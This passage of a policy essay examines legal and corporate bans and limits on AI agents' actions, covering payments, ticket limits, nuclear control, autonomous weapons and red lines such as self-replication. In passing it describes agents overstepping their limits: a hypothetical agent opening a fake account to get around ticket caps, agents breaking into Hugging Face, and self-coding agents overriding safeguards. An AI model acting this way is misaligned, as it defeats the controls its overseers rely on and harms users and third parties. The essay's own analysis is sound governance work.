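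The EU's cap on repeated execution would also suit agents well. An agent that had to stop after 20 sales below cost until someone at Anthropic restarted it would not have sold many metal cubes at a loss. With such a cap, a person has to check at regular intervals for a pattern across many sales, but doesn't have to judge each one.

Other parts depend on features of markets that agents' actions lack. Every order has a price and a size, and a widely traded share has a reference price at any moment, so software can detect an absurd order without information about why someone placed it. Sending an email or deleting a folder has no reference price that software could use to detect a mistake.

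In some cases, the software can use counts to limit the size of an agent's actions, such as how many records it reads, people it writes to or files it deletes in an hour. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Yue's inbox even after the agent lost its instruction. But counts don't measure importance, and the OpenClaw agent that attacked a volunteer needed to publish only one article.

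Orders also come in a few standard forms, such as buy, sell, change and cancel, so nobody has to guess what an order does. Agents use tools written by thousands of unconnected developers, so Yan's software had to infer what a tool does and was sometimes wrong. Banks and card networks could standardise payments by agents in a similar way, but email, file storage and web pages have no equivalent of the exchange that every order must pass through.

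A trading firm can also pay to get out of a mistake. Knight sold its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. Knight's loss was severe, but its size was known by the evening. A kill switch also helps in trading because it cancels orders that nobody has yet accepted. An agent's actions can be cancelled this way only if the deployer has built in a delay, as with the file of payments that the bank doesn't send until evening.

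Even payments, the closest match to orders, can have a combined effect that no limit measures. Thoughtworks' *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority* gives the example of ten purchases that each follow the rules but together make a company dependent on one supplier. Software can compute a trader's exposure after every order, but to measure dependence on a supplier it would need information about the company's contracts, its habits and what its buyers know about the alternatives. Most companies have never written that down in a form that software could check.

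## Acts that agents are forbidden to perform

Trading software that is subject to a limit may still act below it, but some rules bar software from an act entirely, or at least from making the final decision. Very few laws forbid an AI system to perform an act even with a person's approval. Most bans on AI only forbid a system to act alone, and the act is lawful if a human makes the decision.

Prohibitions take four forms, all of which the retailer could use:

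- Absolute: the agent may never delete the payment log, whoever asks.
- Conditional on a human decision: the agent may not refuse a customer's refund unless an employee has decided to.
- Limited to a sector: the agent may sell vitamins but may not advise on medication.
- Limited to a size: the agent may not order more than 500 units of one product.

Real rules often combine these forms.

### Refusing treatment and giving therapy

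California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health plans and health insurers from letting AI tools deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history. The law restricts only decisions that go against the patient, so it does not stop an insurer's agent from approving an operation by itself. Texas and Arizona passed similar laws in 2025.

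Outsiders cannot easily tell whether insurers comply, because a refusal carries a physician's name however briefly the physician reviewed the claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California's wording would not allow a 1.2-second review, but a regulator would need the insurer's time records to discover one.

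Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on therapy, which is also in force. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The rule on conversations is a true ban because a therapist cannot lift it by approving what the software writes, whereas the rule on treatment plans only requires prior approval.

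The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such laws, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for legal clarity. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support, so the maker of an app marketed as a wellness companion could argue that the law doesn't cover it.

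### Owning property and running companies

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, would declare that AI systems cannot own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends this December. Idaho and Utah already have laws against treating AI as a legal person.

These rules change less than they seem to. The retailer's agent already owns nothing, because the goods it buys belong to the retailer. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has long required every director to be a natural person. A company can comply with all these rules and still let an agent make nearly every decision, as long as a person holds the title and signs the documents.

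### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

The closest thing in American law to a size limit on automated buying applies to event tickets. The U.S. Congress's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) forbids "any person" to bypass the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of sale. It also forbids people to sell tickets obtained that way if they took part in the bypassing, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues with room for more than 200 people and exempts security research.

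The Act doesn't mention bots outside its name, and buying tickets with software is legal if the software complies with the seller's controls. Congress also didn't limit how many tickets a person can buy, so the only limit is one the seller posts, such as six per buyer.

The Act's wording has mattered in court. The ticket broker Key Investment Group argued that the Act did not apply to it because it did not use bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), a federal court in Maryland rejected both that argument and the claim that the Act was too vague, and let the case proceed in April. The FTC alleges that the company and its co-defendants obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and used 277 of them to buy 1,530 tickets to one Bruce Springsteen concert with a four-ticket limit.

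The FTC has rarely enforced the Act. It brought its first cases in January 2021, four years after the Act passed, against three New York brokers. The judgments totaled more than $31 million, but the FTC suspended all but $3.7 million because the brokers couldn't pay. It sued Key Investment Group in August 2025. The National Consumers League said this was only the second time in nearly a decade that the FTC had enforced the Act.

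Enforcement has since picked up:

- In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, as Inside Privacy's *FTC sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for deceptive pricing tactics* reports. The suit alleges that Ticketmaster enabled scalpers and profited from their tactics. According to Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, a judge let it go ahead a year later.
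- In July 2026, the broker Elite Events agreed to a penalty of more than $10.7 million, of which the FTC will collect $300,000, under 3%, again because the defendants couldn't pay the rest.
- In October 2026, the FTC sued REPS & Company. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits* reports an alleged 18.5 million tickets and at least $120.8 million in resale profits.

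The alleged buying in the last two cases relied largely on human labour. Elite Events allegedly employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, and REPS allegedly had workers, mostly in the Philippines, operate thousands of accounts. Both companies would have found it much easier to escape a law that banned only automated buying. The scale of the alleged purchases also suggests that a ban in force for ten years did little to deter brokers who expected not to be caught.

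The Act could also catch an ordinary user of an AI agent. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy eight seats together when the limit is six, and the agent opens a second account under a made-up name. The agent has circumvented a control, and the user is the only person who can be held responsible. Civil penalties require actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, so a user who never saw the second account would have a defence, though a weaker one if they resold the tickets.

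No law anywhere seems to forbid AI agents from making payments above a set sum. The payment thresholds described earlier trigger human approval or customer authentication, and the thresholds for agents come from guidance. A company that wants a hard cap on its agent's payments has to set one itself.

### Nuclear weapons

Deciding to use a nuclear weapon is the act that governments most widely agree to reserve for people. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists commitments to human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and similar statements from India and Pakistan, but none of these is an enforceable ban.

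The American statute is weaker than summaries of it suggest. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as a "sense of Congress", a phrase for statements of opinion. The section is in force and addresses the government but contains no penalty. The Trump administration reaffirmed the human role in May 2026.

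In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) called it the first step of its kind between the two countries and said it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

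The two presidents' sentence would also allow a president to order a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, since a human would have made the decision. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise of human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. A false warning from unsupervised software would break that promise. Outsiders cannot check compliance with either statement, and according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

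A Senate bill would go further and prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The summary includes no exception for human approval, so the prohibition is close to absolute. However, the bill would allow autonomous weapons to use lethal force with "appropriate human judgment and supervision".

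The bill is not law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported committee approval of rules in this area in July. But the annual defence bill, which usually carries such rules, stalled in the Senate that month when a vote to begin debate failed 50–46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

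President Trump and President Xi reached a wider understanding in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement (the article uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching the system on.

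### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The decision does not yet prohibit anything, and a group of government experts has two years to draft a text and recommend whether it should be binding.

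Countries disagreed over how far to go. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that decisions under the convention need consensus, so one country can block a new measure.

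UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The conference's president similarly distinguished weapons that humanitarian law prohibits from weapons that states can regulate. If the experts keep this distinction, the instrument will need both bans and review requirements, and most of the argument will be over which weapons fall under each.

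### Proposed red lines

In AI policy, a red line is a limit that no system should cross, whoever runs it. One of the best-known lists comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also proposed red lines against seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously and deceiving the system's developers.

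The line on copying forbids the act only without human approval, and its scope depends on what "copy itself" means. Many coding agents start more instances of the same model to divide up a task, and a literal reading would require a person to approve each one. A narrower reading would cover only a system that installs itself on computers its operator doesn't control, which is much rarer and more alarming. The scientists' statement isn't binding, so no authority has had to choose between these readings.

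In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It gave self-replication as one example of an act to prohibit. As of December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

Narrower proposals concern nuclear rivals. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested that the United States and China forbid AI to decide on its own whether to use nuclear weapons, or to attack nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The Straits Times reports in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that neither government has endorsed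 these ideas.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Russia objects to using the phrase in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

### Limits that companies set

The bans that most users of agents encounter come from companies. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, which is a ban, and to ask for confirmation before purchases, which is a form of prior approval. Both rules relied at least partly on the model's training, which makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. In August 2025, Anthropic instead blocked its browser agent from whole categories of website, including financial services. This block is broader than a ban on transfers because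 it also stops the agent from reading a user's bank balance.

Claude Code's automated review is designed never to approve certain actions, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". These include sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Companies can add their own rules, which hold even if an employee asks the agent to break them. The bans restrict only the agent, and only in the automated mode, so a user can still switch modes or run the command personally. They also depend on the automated reviewer recognising the action, so "never approve" describes its design and not a measured success rate.

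Companies also restrict other people's agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me" agents and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. eBay can close the accounts of users who break this rule, but many violations may go unnoticed because an agent using an ordinary browser looks much like a human customer.

### Uses and practices under Article 5

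Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The article has applied since February 2025. It binds both providers and deployers, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, so these prohibitions apply to them whether or not they are high-risk.

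Article 5 mostly defines forbidden practices by their purpose or their effect on people. For example, an agent might open a warehouse worker's camera feed to look for signs of distress. The same tool call can be lawful if the aim is to prevent accidents and unlawful if the aim is to find out who is bored. A runtime check can block the call but can't determine the deployer's purpose from it. Article 5 does not, however, forbid an agent from emptying a bank account or deleting a customer database.

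The provision closest to a rule about acts is Article 5's ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places. The ban has narrow exceptions, which generally require prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases, the police may start using the system first if they request authorisation within 24 hours. Even with authorisation, nobody may rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms a person's legal position.

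### Drafting a ban on large transfers

A legislator might fill the gap on payments with a single clause: "An agent may not transfer more than $10,000." Each part of this clause causes problems, although the wording looks clear.

The clause doesn't establish who counts as the payer. The retailer's agent has no money and cannot be fined. Since the bank moves the retailer's money, the retailer could argue that the agent never transferred anything. A court would probably reject that argument, but it would still have to decide whether the retailer, the agent's provider or the employee who wrote the instructions had broken the rule. The clause should therefore prohibit the deployer from letting an agent release such a payment. "Cause" would be too broad, because an agent that recommends a supplier helps to cause every payment a person later makes to that supplier.

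It is also unclear whether a one-click approval lifts the ban. If the agent fills in a $12,000 payment and an employee presses "approve", one could argue that the employee made the transfer. The ban would then be an ordinary approval threshold, and tired reviewers might approve payments without checking them properly. One could also argue that the agent made the transfer, since it chose the recipient and the amount. On that reading, an employee would have to enter the payment personally, much as a Claude Code user has to run a forbidden command themselves. Typing the account number from the supplier's file takes longer than clicking, but it makes a changed number harder to overlook.

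The rule must also account for scheduled payments. The retailer pays $12,000 in rent on the first of each month through a standing order that a manager set up years ago. No AI model is involved, but defining an "agent" as any software that acts automatically would make this payment illegal. Limiting the definition to AI systems that pursue goals would exempt the standing order, but an agent could then evade the rule by scheduling a payment for the bank's ordinary software to send the next day. The rule should therefore depend on who chose the recipient, amount and date, not on which program sends the money.

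A better version might read:

> A deployer must not enable an AI agent to release or schedule payments totaling more than $10,000 to any one other party in any seven days. A person may make a larger payment by entering its recipient and amount in a system the agent cannot use. This rule does not cover payments whose recipient, amount and date a person entered in advance.

The two versions treat common cases differently:

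| Case | Original clause | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a supplier $12,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The agent prepares the same payment and a person clicks "approve" | Unclear | Forbidden |
| The agent recommends the payment and a person enters it separately | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A standing order that a person set up pays $12,000 in rent | Unclear | Allowed |
| The agent schedules a $12,000 payment for tomorrow | Unclear | Forbidden |
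| The agent sends one supplier $6,000 twice in a day | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| The agent moves $50,000 between the retailer's own accounts | Forbidden | Allowed |

The longer version handles split payments with a running total. It uses the word "entered" rather than "approved" because otherwise a manager could click through a list of 400 future payments that the agent had prepared, and all of them would be exempt.

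A ban on large payments still leaves a large gap. The agent could order $50,000 of stock on credit, which releases no money that day but obliges the retailer to pay next month. An employee would then have to enter the payment by hand, for goods that had already arrived. To prevent this, the legislator would have to ban large commitments as well as large payments, and then decide whether a two-year software subscription at $500 a month counts as a $500 commitment or a $12,000 one.

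## Arguments for and against outright bans

A ban on large payments by agents would stop the retailer's good payments as well as the bad ones. Whether the ban is sensible depends on how much harm a reviewer would miss and what the retailer would do instead of using the agent.

### Losses that nobody can repair

Fines and compensation can deter harmful acts and pay for some of the damage, but they can't make a leaked secret private again. Supporters of bans therefore often begin their case with irreversible acts.

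In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) suggest that EU contract law should list transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. Their candidates include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a standard amount, such as €1 million. They argue that "clear ex ante lines reduce uncertainty for counterparties" and protect companies from ruinous commitments that an agent makes by mistake or because somebody has manipulated it.

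Limits like these already apply to people. German commercial law lets a business give an employee general authority to act for it, but the employee can't use that authority to sell the business itself, and can sell land only if the owner specifically allows it.

A limit on an agent's legal powers can work without fines. If an agent has no legal power to agree to a €2 million order, a supplier who accepts one has no contract, so the supplier has a good reason to phone the company first. But this does little to stop an agent from deleting data or sending messages, and a thief who has received a transfer won't return it just because the contract was void.

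*The Interposition Problem*, an essay Stefano Valente posted on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, proposes banning more acts. Valente wants the law to define a "non-delegable core" of acts that an agent may not carry out by itself even if its user consents. These are irreversible acts closely tied to who a person is, such as ending an important relationship or making a high-stakes public statement. The core also includes irrevocable payments above a threshold the user chooses, but this is a weak protection because a user could set the threshold at $10 million.

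A ban on irreversible actions would be too broad unless it covered only those that could cause a large loss. When Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and the example it gave was sending an email to a customer. Opponents of a ban can cite this figure to argue that the problem is small, and supporters can cite it to argue that a ban would disrupt little. However, Claude classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, so the share may be higher for agents that pay bills or write to customers.

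### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want to ban a kind of agent instead of an act. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems in five levels by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, which they call full autonomy, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

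Mitchell and colleagues argue that the last step, to agents that write their own code, removes the developers' means of limiting harm. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches that its developers didn't foresee, and may override their safeguards. After considering 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, they find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

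Supporters of bans also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident supports human control only when reviewers have independent evidence to check, which someone reading an approval prompt usually lacks.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that highly capable AI could offset human error or help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but they argue that people should keep some control even over such systems. They reviewed products and literature, which can't show how much risk each level of autonomy adds. They also find that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of "no clear benefit".

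Companies have not followed this advice. Agents that write and run code are now ordinary products, and many Claude Code users let it do so without approval. The 2025 paper said companies were holding back from agents that make purchases autonomously, but Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* describes agents that already complete purchases for shoppers. No government seems to have adopted the proposed ban.

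However, the paper's warning gained weight in July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face and came close to the loss of control it described. All four of the paper's authors worked at Hugging Face when they wrote it.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites the call for a ban but treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capability. If that is right, developers can build very capable agents without making them fully autonomous, and they can't excuse full autonomy as inevitable.

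Mitchell and Ghosh's later paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describes how the work of supervising agents wears people down, which makes the semi-autonomous agents they recommended in 2025 look less safe. But it recommends better support for overseers and doesn't repeat the call for a ban.

### When approval gives false comfort

Another argument for bans is that an approval step can be worse than none, because a company may take risks it would avoid if it knew nobody was really checking. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that "theoretical capacity to intervene is insufficient" unless the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop an act before it does harm. Verfassungsblog (2025) also warns that the human involvement EU laws require may only appear to provide oversight.

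These critics don't necessarily want bans. Artzt and deVadoss want human review at clear thresholds. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that agents' autonomy strains traditional oversight, but it makes recommendations to builders and deployers, and its conclusion is titled "Living with delegation".

A short calculation shows when poor review justifies a ban. Suppose that an act has a benefit B and a probability p of causing a loss L. A review costs c and catches the share d of harmful acts. The average value of each act is then:

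- B − pL if the agent may act freely
- B − p(1 − d)L − c if someone reviews the act
- 0 if the law bans it

Suppose an act is worth $50 to the retailer, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million, and costs $5 to review. Allowing it without review loses $50 on average, because the expected harm is $100.

If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful acts, as Anthropic's testers did, the remaining expected harm and the cost of review total about $91 per act. This exceeds the average benefit of an act by $41, so a ban is better. At the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's automated review, the total falls to $16, and each reviewed act yields an average net gain of $34 that a ban would forgo. Review and a ban are equally good at a catch rate of 55%.

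False comfort is therefore a reason to ban an act only if no person or software can review it well enough. If software or a more careful reviewer can exceed the break-even rate, requiring better review makes more sense than a ban.

The result also depends heavily on p:

| Chance of the $1 million loss | Free use | Review that catches 13.6% | Review that catches 89% | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +$40 | +$36 | +$44 | $0 |
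| 1 in 10,000 | −$50 | −$41 | +$34 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$950 | −$819 | −$65 | $0 |

Poor review is worse than no review when the loss is very rare, because the review costs more than it saves. If the chance of loss is as high as one in 1,000, a ban is better, because even good review lets through too much harm.

### Where the calculation fails

Nobody can know p this precisely for a new agent. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without a failure. With less evidence, a supporter of bans can assume the worst row of the table and an opponent the best. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. A ban puts that burden on the company that wants to use the agent, while free use leaves it on anyone who might be harmed.

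An act that is profitable on average can also carry a small chance of a catastrophic loss. If the agent performs 1,000 of these acts a year and 89% of the harmful ones are caught, the retailer gains $34,000 a year on average. It also has a 1.1% chance each year of losing $1 million at least once, which grows to about 10% over ten years. A large bank could absorb that loss, but a shop with $800,000 in savings would go out of business. Some losses, such as deaths, have no agreed price, so the calculation can't settle whether to accept a small chance of them.

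The formula gives a company the wrong incentive when outsiders bear the harm. Suppose that 90% of the $1 million loss falls on other people and the company can only get the poor reviewers. Free use is then worth $40 per act to the company and review $36, so it will choose free use, even though free use still loses $50 per act for everyone together. Making the company liable for the whole loss would correct this if the company could pay, but a penalty may far exceed what it has, as in the ticket brokers' cases.

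Banning agents from an act produces neither gain nor loss only if nobody performs the act at all. If an agent may not make a payment, an employee will probably make it instead, and people make mistakes too, as Citibank's accidental payment to Revlon's lenders showed.

Suppose entering a payment by hand costs $10 in staff time. If employees make a $1 million mistake once in every 50,000 payments, a payment under the ban is worth $20 on average, which is better than with poor review of the agent but worse than with good review. If employees are as error-prone as the agent, each payment loses $60 on average, so the ban is worse than letting the agent act freely.

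Supporters of bans can reply that an employee usually makes a given mistake once, while an agent may repeat it in thousands of payments. That is a good reason to limit an agent's total payments, but it isn't evidence that a person is safer on a single payment. A legislator who wants to ban an act should compare the agent with the employees who would replace it, but companies rarely publish their employees' error rates.

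### Sign-off as a way round a ban

Opponents point out that a company can get around a ban by having a person approve the agent's decisions. Requiring employees to enter a payment themselves makes this harder, but they can still copy the agent's recommendation without thinking about it.

Valente calls the problem "agency laundering": the user formally authorises an act that the agent has in effect decided. The agent might present its request at a bad moment, for example, or make refusal much more work than approval. Valente proposes that regulators test for this before an agent goes on sale, using three signs:

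- People approve most requests almost immediately.
- They nearly always choose the same option.
- They approve serious acts as readily as trivial ones.

These signs don't prove carelessness, but they would help an inspector decide which companies to investigate. The objection is also less damaging to bans than it seems, because approving an agent's actions without checking them is an even easier way around a review requirement than around a ban.

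### Rules against standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards. "An agent may not pay more than $10,000" is a rule, while the AI Act's requirement that oversight measures be "commensurate with the risks" is a standard, because a company may not find out which measures it needs until an authority judges its conduct.

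In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to do what lawmakers intended when they can work out cheaply what a rule requires.

Suppose a rule for agents costs a regulator $2 million to write and each company $100 to understand. A standard costs $500,000 to write, but each company needs $2,100 of legal advice. The rule is cheaper once it applies to more than 750 companies. Since far more companies than that use agents to do similar things, the theory implies that rules are better for common acts such as payments. A standard makes more sense for rare or unfamiliar acts, because a detailed rule may never save enough to cover the cost of writing it.

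This supports precise wording more than it supports bans. A review requirement can be a precise rule, such as "two people must approve any payment above $10,000," and a ban can be a vague standard, such as "no agent may take unreasonable risks." Bans are easier to enforce in one respect. An inspector can search bank records for a forbidden payment, but checking a review requirement also involves finding out whether the reviewers really looked.

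A simple rule will block some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. A $10,000 limit, for example, stops a safe $12,000 payment and allows a disastrous one of $9,000. Kaplow treats this problem as separate from whether to use a rule at all, because a rule can be simple or complex. Lawmakers can add exceptions for rent or new suppliers and still have a rule, though it then takes more work to write and follow.

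#### Lines that go out of date

A rule fixed in advance can also become outdated. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, predates the wide use of agents. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable.

The technology is also speeding up. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. The Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. At one doubling every four months, the tasks would become about 1,000 times longer in that time.

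Limits based on the size of a harm should stay useful longer than limits based on technology. A $1 million loss will matter as much to a small company in five years as it does now. But a ban on agents that write and run their own code would now cover many everyday programming tools.

A legislature can also keep a rule current by letting another body set the details. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI, treats how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it as separate questions. A law could forbid agents from making payments above a limit and let a financial regulator set and update that limit for each sector.

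#### Anthropic's advice and the cost of lost benefits

In February 2026, Anthropic advised governments that it was "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns", such as human approval of every action. It said the focus should be on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, which in Kaplow's terms is a standard rather than a rule.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and a broad standard would probably also give it more freedom in designing its products. Its advice is still reasonable for approval prompts, since people catch few problems when they click through them. But the advice is about how people supervise agents, so a government could follow it and still ban a few acts outright.

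In a separate policy paper, Anthropic warns that overly prescriptive approaches could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best, and slow the adoption of a technology that matters for US productivity. Anthropic also accepts that too little attention to security will lead to serious harm.

Lost benefits are a strong argument against broad bans but a weak one against narrow bans, because the loss depends mostly on a ban's scope. If the retailer makes ten payments a day above the limit and each takes ten minutes to enter by hand, a ban on those payments costs $100 a day in staff time. A ban on every irreversible act would cover all 2,000 daily payments and cost $20,000 a day.

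### Competition and relocation

Companies can forbid their own agents from doing dangerous things, but a limit that slows the work gives an advantage to competitors without one. Supporters of legal bans argue that companies will therefore loosen their voluntary limits.

Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment of AI models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy on 24 February.

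Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development and replaced the fixed trigger with more flexible responses. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's explanation that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also says the new version makes its decisions more transparent.

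The old pledge was about building models, so it is only an analogy for limits on what agents do. But it was a conditional ban that a company imposed on itself, and the company gave competition as a reason for removing it. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without regulation. This is a good argument for binding law, but not for a ban in particular, because a legal duty to review agents' actions would also bind every competitor.

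Opponents reply that business will move to countries with looser laws. The AI Act limits this by covering providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use there. A company could still stop offering an agent in Europe, and European law does little for people elsewhere whom the agent harms.

The risk of relocation also varies by business. A software developer or trading firm can move an agent's work abroad fairly easily. The retailer has its shops, staff and suppliers in one place, so it is unlikely to leave the country just to avoid having an employee enter ten payments a day.

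### Whether existing law is enough

In *Chilling autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper, Cihon argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give governments the tools they need to steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. If these laws work, a new ban would impose a burden while adding little protection.

A Canadian case supports this view. Hacker and Holweg recount that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. The airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate agent that it wasn't responsible for. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, without needing any law about AI.

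Other cases will be harder than the Air Canada dispute, which involved one customer and one wrong answer, because a harmful result may come from hundreds of steps by several agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that tort law, which covers compensation for harm, traditionally looks for a clear link between a person's intent and the result. Consumer law assumes that a human buyer reads the disclosures before a purchase. Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Liability also applies only after the loss, so it doesn't answer the argument about irreversible harm.

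The Bank of England now seems less confident in existing law. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters in June that the Bank had signalled a need for AI-specific rules, after years of saying that its existing frameworks were enough. Breeden said in the same speech that those frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Pinsent Masons also reports that Breeden called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic".

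Breeden's remark is an argument against requiring people to approve every act. It doesn't count against banning a few acts, and may even strengthen the case for doing so. If people can't review everything, a bank has to decide what to do about acts that are too dangerous to leave unreviewed, and it could forbid them. But Breeden also described AI as a likely source of long-term economic growth and asked for more sophisticated governance, which suggests a preference for controls rather than bans.

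Hacker and Holweg take a position between these views. They see "no major urgency for regulatory reform" of the AI Act because cybersecurity and liability laws cover many of the risks. But they want contract law to list acts that agents may not perform, and they want mandatory minimum review intervals for high-risk agents. These positions are compatible if existing law is adequate for most acts and needs only a short list of exceptions.

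### Temporary and conditional bans

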